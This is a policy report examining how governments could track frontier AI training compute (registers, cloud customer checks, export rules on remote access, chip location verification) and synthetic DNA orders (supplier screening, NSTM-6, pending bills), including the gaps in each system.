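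The register would be enforced mainly through developers' customers. Businesses would have to verify that a frontier model was registered before using it, as a bank would when adding a chatbot to its app. An unregistered model would then lose business customers even if no official had heard of it. This seems a cheap and effective way to reach companies that sell their models openly. It would not reach a model that a developer kept for its own staff, because that model has no outside customers and the duty to register begins only at release. Downloadable models would also be a problem, since anyone can copy and rename them.

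### How much computing a frontier model takes

To learn about a model before its release, officials have to look at the computing. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that a developer gets 40% of that speed:

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.46 × 10^19 operations per chip per day

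10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 96 days

A developer with 100,000 of these chips could reach the American threshold for a frontier model in about 29 days. With 1,000 chips, it would take almost eight years. Nobody crosses the threshold by accident or on a few borrowed machines, which is the main reason tracking computing power is feasible. But the number of chips needed falls as chips improve. If each chip were three times as fast, about 33,000 would do the same work in the same time, so a rule should count operations per second instead of chips.

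### Reports on training runs and clusters

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to collect this information from developers every three months. Companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months, and any cluster (a group of chips joined by a fast network) that could do more than 10^20 operations a second. Commerce would then have asked them about matters such as the security of the model weights and the results of safety tests.

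A cluster of that size would contain 100,000 of the chips in the example, so the developer with 30,000 chips would have had to report its training run but not its cluster. A company that owned 100,000 chips and only rented them out would have had to report the cluster, so officials would have known where someone could train a frontier model in future. Cluster reports are also easier to check than reports of training runs, because a building full of chips stays in place, while a finished training run leaves only files.

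Commerce based the proposal on President Biden's executive order and did not complete it after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, set the same capacity of 10^20 operations a second as its reporting threshold for data centres. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

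American companies therefore have no general federal duty to report a large training run on their own chips. Since then, the government has focused mostly on whether Chinese companies are obtaining American chips. The resulting systems provide a good deal of information about computing abroad but very little about what developers are training in the United States.

### What cloud providers know about their customers

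A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. It usually does not look at the customer's code or data, but it can tell when a customer keeps 30,000 chips busy for three months. Know-your-customer checks also establish the customer's identity, much as they do for buyers of synthetic DNA.

Under the Romney bill, for example, chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, internet address and beneficial owners, and the place where the customer would use the product. They would also have had to keep these records and report customers who might threaten national security. Commerce had proposed a similar rule for cloud providers in January 2024, which would have required them to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with hacking. The department did not finish the rule before Biden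 left office.

Without such a rule, renting became a way around the limits on selling chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that from October 2023 American rules barred exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies based in China, but did not expressly bar renting those companies computing power there. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned cloud providers they might face penalties if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer was training models for a company based in China.

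On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule that deals directly with renting, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work. The rule also covers access through a middleman, and chips that a data centre already has if it later starts renting them to such a company.

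Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The chip in the example does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

This matches the estimate of about 750 H100s in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running for a full year, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold for systemic risk. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit is low enough to cover a company renting far less computing power than it would need to train a frontier model.

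Data centres and their suppliers will keep most of the new records. The supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns each one. Suppliers have a strong reason to insist on this information because, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law presumes that they know of a forbidden use if the data centre refuses.

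Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless an American company is receiving them. Exports under that exception must be reported to Commerce every month, with the companies involved, their ultimate owners, the destination and the number of chips. Officials will be able to add up the chip numbers to see how much computing American companies are building in each of the five countries.

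The control on data centres depends on a customer's nationality, not on what the customer is training. A British developer could rent 30,000 chips in a British data centre without triggering it. A Chinese company might rent through a front company, which good paperwork does not always expose. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

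A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. The rule adds up capacity at linked sites, but an operator cannot easily see what its customer is renting elsewhere. Splitting the chips up this way slows training, since they have to exchange information constantly and slow connections between sites leave them idle.

The Commerce Department may not have the legal power to regulate renting computing power in this way. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department used to advise that its export rules did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The department had also supported a bill to give it this power. Congress could settle the question, since one of the chip bills now awaiting a final vote also limits remote access.

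### Following chips after their sale

Customer records are of little use for tracking chips that a buyer has secretly resold. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a distributor or shell company imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, which is a third of the cluster in the example.

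The Chip Security Act would make exporters keep track of where advanced chips go. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version, lists several acceptable methods. Inspectors could visit the buyer's site and count the chips. An American company that kept continuous control of its chips could certify that it still had them all. The chips could also undergo an automatic location check.

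The automatic check works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key in its hardware so that no other machine can answer for it. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 500 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer.

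IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that this method reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored before installation. This is a serious gap because much of the smuggling happens in transit. However, a chip that never checks in after its expected installation date is a warning sign. IAPS suggests using the automatic checks first and, when something looks wrong, either sending inspectors or asking for a video tour, which costs less than a visit but is easier to fake.

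Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already do part of this by estimating which country a chip is in from the delay in its communications. By default, customers do not have to share the location with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the software for Commerce Department audits (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused (Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026)).

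The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, shows how little a seller may know about its chips after delivery. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and faces allegations, which it denies, that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had examined all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every chip. Nvidia promised in December 2025 to visit again, but in November 2026 it would not say whether it had. Later that month the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, according to Lau and colleagues.

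Even a perfect count of chips during an inspection shows only where they were that day. Regular automatic checks could show within days that chips had stopped responding or moved abroad. But these checks could not show that someone in China was renting the chips remotely, so officials need customer records as well as chip locations.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the Chip Security Act cleared its last obstacle to inclusion in the final annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law. Eastland says it would oblige the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. That choice would matter a great deal, because an inventory that a dishonest buyer fills in offers far less assurance than a signed reply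 from the chip.

### Watching data centres from outside

Even if a data centre's owner reports nothing, satellite photographs show construction, new power lines and rows of cooling equipment, often months before the chips arrive. Infrared images can show whether the cooling equipment is giving off heat. Planning documents and electricity contracts help identify the owner.

If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the 30,000-chip cluster would use about 42 megawatts. A power company would notice a customer of that size but could not be sure what the customer was doing, because a data centre used to store files or answer questions for millions of users can need just as much power. Detailed meter readings may help, since thousands of chips often work and pause together during training, which makes power use swing up and down.

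Governments can also ask data centres for information about their chips and electricity. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA). Collecting both figures is sensible because officials can compare them. A site that has imported 10,000 chips but uses almost no electricity may have sent the chips somewhere else.

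### Checking a training run from the chips' own records

None of these systems shows what a cluster has trained. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposes a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally save a short code that identifies the model weights in its memory without revealing them. The developer would keep a full record of its training, including the data, the code and copies of the weights from different stages.

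Inspectors would then read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for them. To check the answer, they would take the weights from one stage, repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether they got the weights of the next stage. A developer could not easily pass off a large secret run as several small ones, because the invented records would not reproduce the fingerprints.

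The inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has 3 million AI chips and a secret training run uses 30,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, and every chip in the run has saved at least one fingerprint, the chance that they miss the run is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the run uses only 3,000 chips, the chance rises to about 74%.

The proposal goes further than any of the laws and bills above, and it is also the furthest from being put into practice. Chip makers would have to build the recording into their chips, and officials would need a complete list of chips and their owners to draw a fair sample. Repeating the training would also be difficult, because tiny differences in how chips round numbers can add up and produce different weights.

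### What each system would miss

A developer could try to avoid notice by dividing the 96-day run among three sites with 10,000 chips each. Or it might find a more efficient method that needs only 10^25 operations, which 3,000 chips could do in the same time.

A thief who copied the finished weights would not have to train anything. A model with 5 × 10^11 weights, stored at two bytes each, fits in a one-terabyte file and could run on about 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

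| System | Run divided among three sites | Run with a tenth of the computing | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of developers | Lists the company, not the run | May not list the company | Does not list the thief |
| Register of models | Lists the model at release | Lists it only if the entry test is low enough | Misses a renamed copy |
| Reports of runs above 10^26 operations | Include it, if the developer adds up the sites | Miss it | Miss it |
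| Reports of clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it |
| Cloud customer checks | Each provider may know of only a third | Show a customer with 3,000 chips | Show an ordinary small customer |
| Commerce rule on renting | Covers it only if the customer is from a restricted country | Same | Far below the limit |
| Chip location checks | Show the chips, not their use | Same | Show a few ordinary chips |
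| Satellites and power data | Show three sites of about 14 megawatts | Show about 4 megawatts, which is easy to overlook | Miss it |
| Shavit's fingerprints | Likely to reveal it | Could easily miss it | Very unlikely to reveal it |

Splitting a training run across providers is the easiest evasion to address, because officials who receive reports from every provider can add them together. More efficient training is harder to address because it can stay below any fixed compute threshold. Tracking computing power is almost no help against copied model weights. The November rule also removed an export control on model weights that Commerce had never enforced. That control would have made some transfers illegal, but it would not have revealed thefts.

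### Privacy and commercial objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements for location checks new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it hard to argue that tracking is unworkable, though software that honest customers install may still fail against smugglers.

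The cost to the government looks small. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, estimated that the Chip Security Act would require ten more staff at the export-control bureau and cost $12 million over 2026–2031. That figure excludes spending by chip makers and their customers.

A more serious concern is that any tracking feature might give attackers or the US government a way into the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access that only one commercial phone ever used. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Foreign customers who share that worry could buy from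 other suppliers, and American officials would then learn less about their computing.

Supporters reply that the check needs very little information. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that a chip can confirm its location without sending any of the user's data. The Center for AI Safety, which also supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that the law does not require a kill switch or any other feature that would limit how a chip works. These are good answers for a simple location check, but a badly written update could still create a weakness.

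Confidentiality is harder to protect if the government also wants to know what customers are doing. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI objects that one version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification", or checks on the tasks that chips perform. A cloud provider that reported those tasks could expose a hospital's research or a company's unreleased product. Limiting the reports to customers who use thousands of chips for weeks would exempt nearly all customers, and asking only for the total number of operations would protect most of the others. Registers raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. A list of every frontier model's size, data and hardware would be valuable to a competitor or a spy, so McKernon and colleagues want the sensitive entries kept confidential.

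Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could operate. Officials could then stop a smuggled chip from working, which the Chip Security Act would not let them do. But whoever controlled the licences could also switch off a lawful customer's chips, so the assurance about kill switches would no longer hold.

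## How could governments track synthetic DNA?

Governments that want to track synthetic DNA start with the companies that sell it, because these suppliers see both the sequence and the buyer. A cloud provider, by contrast, can rent out thousands of chips without learning what its customer is training.

### Why check at the supplier

Suppliers of synthetic DNA did not always check what they were making. Gerhard's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts how a Guardian reporter bought parts of the smallpox genome by mail in 2006. The parts were far from a working virus, but the purchase alarmed the industry. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records and report worrying orders to the authorities. The US health department's *Screening Framework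 Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) later set similar baseline standards for the whole industry, but they are not legally binding.

Support for a legal duty is now unusually broad. A letter of 3 June calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping in the United States, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Some of them have an interest in the outcome, because screening by DNA suppliers takes some pressure off AI companies to stop their models from giving dangerous answers, and suppliers that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost. But Nobel laureates and former national security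 officials, who have less to gain, also support the letter.

Screening suppliers covers only one route to a dangerous organism. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch (王). The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has started a separate programme on other routes, including live pathogens, automated laboratories and contract research companies (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

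### Following one order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a 1,200-nucleotide piece of a dangerous virus for a vaccine project. A nucleotide is one letter of the genetic code.

The supplier first confirms that the customer and their university exist, that the customer works there, and that the delivery address belongs to a laboratory. A regular customer may pass within minutes, while a new company with no website takes longer.

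Software then compares the sequence with known sequences of concern, usually in overlapping windows. An order of 1,200 nucleotides contains 1,200 − 200 + 1 = 1,001 windows of 200 nucleotides, or 1,151 windows of 50. The shorter window adds little work for an order this long, and it allows screening of orders of 50 to 199 nucleotides, which are too short to fill a 200-nucleotide window. It also causes more false alarms, because harmless and dangerous organisms are more likely to share short stretches of DNA than long ones.

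In this case the software finds a match, so an employee reviews the order. The employee asks about the project's purpose and whether the laboratory has permission to work with the virus, and may call the university's biosafety officer. This step is expensive. Gronvall told the radio station KBIA that a near match "sucks up the time and energy of a highly-paid employee".

If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier makes and ships the DNA. If not, it refuses the order and reports the buyer. The report matters as much as the refusal, because a buyer refused by one company can otherwise try another.

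Finally, the supplier files a record of the sequence, the customer and its own decision. These records can help investigators trace DNA that turns up later. They can also reveal a worrying pattern across several orders that each looked harmless. According to the June letter, on which GEN reported, people are also less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone can trace it to them.

### What changed between the 2024 framework and NSTM-6

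Until recently, the main American rule was a framework that the White House released in April 2024. It was a condition of federal life-science funding, according to ASPR's official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed it. Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

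They had 90 days and missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, the old framework's timetable remained in effect. Rutgers, a university that had to apply the framework, told its researchers that the screening window would shrink from 200 to 50 nucleotides on 13 October 2026. On the same date, suppliers had to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days beforehand, Ram reported that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

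The White House issued NSTM-6 on 5 November. It keeps the 50-nucleotide limit, so its main change is to have someone other than the supplier test the screening.

| Question | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sell to federal grantees? | Suppliers that declare that they follow the framework | Certified "Adherent Suppliers" |
| Which orders must suppliers screen? | Those with at least 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Those with at least 50 nucleotides |
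| Who picks the screening software? | The supplier | The supplier, but NIST must have verified it |
| Who tests suppliers? | Mostly the suppliers themselves | NIST, including through simulated attacks |
| Who reports a suspicious order? | The supplier | The supplier and the screener |
| What must a benchtop synthesizer do? | The framework covers the sale of the machine | Refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

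Under the 2024 framework, a company could qualify by posting a statement on its website or giving one to its customer and the funding agency (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024)). Suppliers could use commercial, open-source or in-house software, and were supposed to apply NIST standards where these existed (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025)). Careful and careless suppliers could therefore post much the same statement, and customers had no easy way to tell them apart.

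NSTM-6 gives NIST most of the technical work. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, NIST will write the standards for screening and for verifying screeners, and will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Suppliers must verify their customers, report any concern they can't resolve and keep records for at least eight years. The screener, which may be a separate company, must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This second report is a useful safeguard because a supplier may be reluctant to lose a sale.

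The penalties fall on the customer. A grantee that breaks the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to stop individual researchers from making these purchases themselves.

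The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending on about 11 October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money (王). NSTM-6 makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". H.R. 3029, a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, would set aside $5 million a year for 2026–2030 for NIST's work on screening tools and standards. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, which would come out of a larger sum for NIST's laboratories.

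### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

People with a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier, so the check has to be built into the machine. Under NSTM-6, the machine must send each job to a verified screener and wait for permission. It can work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions NIST has verified.

A control inside the machine is much stronger than a check on who buys it, because an employee, a visitor or a thief could misuse a machine sold to a legitimate buyer. But it is harder to guarantee than a control at a supplier, because the owner has physical access to the machine and plenty of time to tamper with it.

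The larger gap is that the policy applies only to new machines, and Gronvall is concerned about the many already in use. According to 王, NSTM-6 encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back existing machines. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

DNA synthesizers are spreading to more countries. DNA Script announced that it had signed up distributors for its machine in Latin America, South Korea and Japan. The machine makes short single strands of DNA within a few hours, which helps researchers who would otherwise wait for a delivery from Europe or the United States. NSTM-6 does not restrict which machine a laboratory in Seoul or Bogotá can buy if the laboratory has no American funding.

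### The same order from two customers

Suppose that a small firm with only private investors orders the same 1,200-nucleotide sequence as the university.

| Step | University laboratory with a federal grant | Firm with only private money |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Must use an Adherent Supplier | Any supplier |
| Customer check | Compulsory | Up to the supplier |
| Comparison with sequences of concern | With software that NIST has verified | With any software, or none |
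| Worrying match | Goes to federal authorities | Up to the supplier |
| Records | At least eight years | As long as the supplier likes |
| Making the DNA in-house | New machine must refuse unauthorised jobs | Machine need not have this control |
| Penalty for avoiding the checks | Loss of federal funding | None under NSTM-6 |

The firm's order would probably go through similar checks at a large supplier, since many of the largest already screen voluntarily. A supplier that has set up verified screening for its university customers may also find it simpler to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped pioneer gene editing and now works on biosecurity, hopes NSTM-6 will have this effect (王).

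However, suppliers are not required to do so, and one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. These suppliers could even gain business from NSTM-6 if customers without federal funding switch to them to avoid the new checks. A malicious buyer is also unlikely to apply for a federal grant. The policy therefore imposes the most checks on customers whom a university and a funding agency already supervise.

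NSTM-6 says officials should implement it in a way that encourages its use for all orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dismisses this as an aspiration because the policy has no way to enforce it.

### Bills that would cover every supplier

Two bills in Congress would close the gap by regulating suppliers directly. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq. It would apply to every supplier that sells to customers in the United States and would use audits and adversarial tests to check that the screening works (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*).

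Beyond synthesis, S. 3741 would set up a "sandbox" at NIST where companies and officials could try out biosecurity tools before anyone wrote them into a rule. The executive branch would have to review all federal powers over biosecurity, plan how to fill the gaps, and begin carrying out that plan under existing law.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed seven months later, on 31 August, and also has bipartisan support. Its official purpose is to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Basing the law on commerce gives Congress authority over sales that involve no federal money. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

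For the private firm in the example, either approach would matter more than any improvement to NSTM-6. Its supplier would have to check the order because of the product being sold, regardless of who is paying. Both the customer and the supplier, which can prevent a dangerous sale, would face consequences for avoiding the checks.

Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to combine them early in the next Congress. Its preferred version would cover suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers, including their sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against sequences including AI-designed ones.

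Congress could also make the rules more permanent. In *The Design*, the commentator aghuff describes how President Biden ordered screening in October 2023, President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and a new order in May 2025 called for a replacement. NSTM-6 is also executive policy, so the next president could withdraw it. Suppliers will be reluctant to spend heavily on a system that may last only until the next election.

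An older objection is that a law would be too rigid. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for voluntary guidelines because regulations are slow to write and hard to update as the technology changes. This is a good reason not to put a list of sequences or a minimum length into a statute. It is a weaker argument against the current bills, because Congress could decide who has to screen and leave the technical details to Commerce and NIST.

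### What tests of the software have found

In October 2025, *Science* published a test of whether screening software could recognise proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers worked on computers and made none of the proteins. The software missed some of the redesigned sequences, and screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper came out, according to Hindustan Times. With the fixes, the programs caught on average about 97% of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work.

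The companies' quick response is encouraging. It is less encouraging that they learned of the problem from another group, because a less responsible group might not have told them. Nobody knows whether the remaining 3% of proteins would have worked, so they were not necessarily dangerous.

A later study in *Nature Communications* tested GED, a program from Ben-Gurion University in Israel that assesses a DNA order as a whole rather than judging each piece separately. GED caught every disguised order in the test data and raised no false alarms, according to *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, a news report from the Vietnamese outlet Tin Tức.

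A program can score perfectly on a researcher's own test data and still make mistakes. For example, if it raises no false alarms on 300 harmless orders, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. The researchers have given their test data to international standards bodies so that others can run the same test on other programs.

Both studies tested software, whereas NIST's simulated attacks will also test suppliers, including the employees who review orders, which should produce more realistic figures. Monrad and colleagues hope that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would pass (0.8 × 0.9).

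That would leave more than a quarter of the market open, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep a malicious buyer from knowing which suppliers might accept an order. Certification makes this harder, because grantees need to know which suppliers are certified.

They add that screening is getting harder. Short pieces of DNA are now easier to join, so screening only gene-length orders no longer gives enough protection, and AI agents may be able to get past many current screening procedures unless suppliers update them. Esvelt likewise thinks that the 50-nucleotide minimum in NSTM-6 still leaves a gap. NIST will therefore have to repeat its tests, since a screener that passes this year may not pass next year.

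### False alarms

Serious attempts at misuse are rare, so most alarms will be false even if the software is good. Suppose that suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them malicious. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

1,000,000 × 1% ≈ 10,000 false alarms

9 ÷ 10,009 ≈ 1 real attempt in every 1,100 alarms

If the screener sent every alarm directly to the FBI, agents would receive about 27 a day, but only one roughly every six weeks would be real. Agents would soon stop reading the alarms carefully.

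One solution is to make the software more accurate. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms a year, and one alarm in 112 would be real. Another is to let suppliers exempt sequences that match a dangerous organism but pose no known risk, as the 2024 framework did (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security). A central list from NIST could do this better, because suppliers would not each have to discover the same harmless matches.

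NIST also has to standardise when and how companies report. As with AI incidents, it could limit urgent reports to serious cases, such as a buyer who fails the customer check or cannot explain the order, and ask companies for regular totals of all other cases. Otherwise, companies could send the FBI a long series of reports about a vaccine researcher's routine purchases.

### Customer privacy

Even confidential records of DNA orders can leak. Under NSTM-6, suppliers will keep them for at least eight years, and a separate screening company may see the sequences too. A thief who broke into either company's systems could learn a good deal about several competitors at once.

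Technology can solve part of this problem. SecureDNA, a free screening service that Esvelt helped found, encrypts sequences before comparing them, so it can look for a match without reading the order. The supplier still knows the sequence, because it needs it to make the DNA.

Encryption can't keep an order secret once screening flags it, because a person then has to look at it. The customer's interest in secrecy then seems weaker than the public's interest in knowing what the order is for. A reasonable compromise would be for suppliers to keep ordinary records and for officials to request them only during an investigation, so that the government doesn't hold a central database of everyone's research.

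### The cost of screening

Gronvall told KBIA that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, so screening takes up a growing share of each sale. If reviewing a flagged order takes two hours at $75 an hour, it costs $150, which may be more than the DNA is worth. But if only one order in 100 needs a review, reviews cost an average of $1.50 per order.

A large supplier can easily absorb that cost. A small one also has to pay for software, staff training and certification, but has fewer orders to spread the cost over. Free software helps, and so would companies that handled screening for many suppliers. Hindustan Times suggests that India could offer such a service cheaply to laboratories at home and in other developing countries. Free software doesn't automatically come with regular updates, so someone still has to pay for them.

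To address cost, Gronvall mainly proposes applying the rule to more buyers, so that careful suppliers are not undercut. But officials should be careful about who helps write the details. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. For example, large suppliers could press for certification requirements that only they could afford.

Universities will have costs as well. Esvelt expects NSTM-6 to create a great deal of work for their biosafety officers.

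### Suppliers in other countries

American rules don't directly bind a supplier that makes DNA abroad for a customer abroad. The usual reply is that many foreign suppliers want American customers. According to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, the United States made up roughly 40% of the world market for synthetic biology. That figure is several years old, but few large suppliers would want to give up the American market even if the share has fallen. Hopkins therefore expects conditions for selling in the United States to spread screening abroad without a treaty.

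A law would put more pressure on foreign suppliers than NSTM-6 does. A foreign supplier can ignore NSTM-6 and still sell to any American company that doesn't receive federal funding, whereas S. 3741 would make screening a condition of selling to any American customer. Even then, a supplier might screen only its American orders unless the law required it to screen all of them. Suppliers that never sell to the United States would have no reason to change.

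Other governments would have to deal with those suppliers. Hopkins identifies similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act would impose binding duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA in the EU. If both the EU and the United States required screening, a supplier that refused would lose access to two of its most valuable markets.

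Different countries' systems also need to be compatible. Otherwise, a supplier in Germany that sells to Boston and Auckland could need three certificates, three lists of sequences and three sets of records for the same order. Hopkins recommends that the United States align its rules with ISO standards, so that several countries would accept the same test.

Border inspections are a poor substitute for screening at the supplier. Synthetic DNA looks like any other clear liquid or white powder, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that American border agents have no standard procedure for identifying biological material they seize.

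## What should biotechnology developers disclose about risky research and biological AI models?

A synthesis record contains a sequence and a customer's name, but not what the customer did with the DNA, how secure the laboratory was, or whether an AI model designed the sequence. Only the laboratory and the model's developer can supply that information. The United States has many rules about experiments, most of them tied to federal funding, but almost none about biological AI models.

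### What American laboratories must declare

The health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which lists pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Anyone who holds, uses or transfers one of them must register, regardless of who funds the work. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, gives the SARS coronavirus as an example of a listed pathogen.

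A list is easy to apply but misses any organism that isn't on it. In *Transforming American Biosecurity*, which argues for reorganising federal oversight, the think tank Federation of American Scientists criticises the list for encouraging researchers to think that work with other organisms raises no security concerns. Health officials also told GAO that adding a new pathogen in an emergency would burden clinics with reports and inspections, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The list may therefore be least complete when a new disease is spreading.

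Institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, must also follow its guidelines on genetically modified material. NIH (2026) compares the current guidelines with a proposed replacement. Institutions must currently register a biosafety committee, update its membership every year, and report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days. They must report some exposures immediately, including any possible exposure at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two strictest levels of containment.

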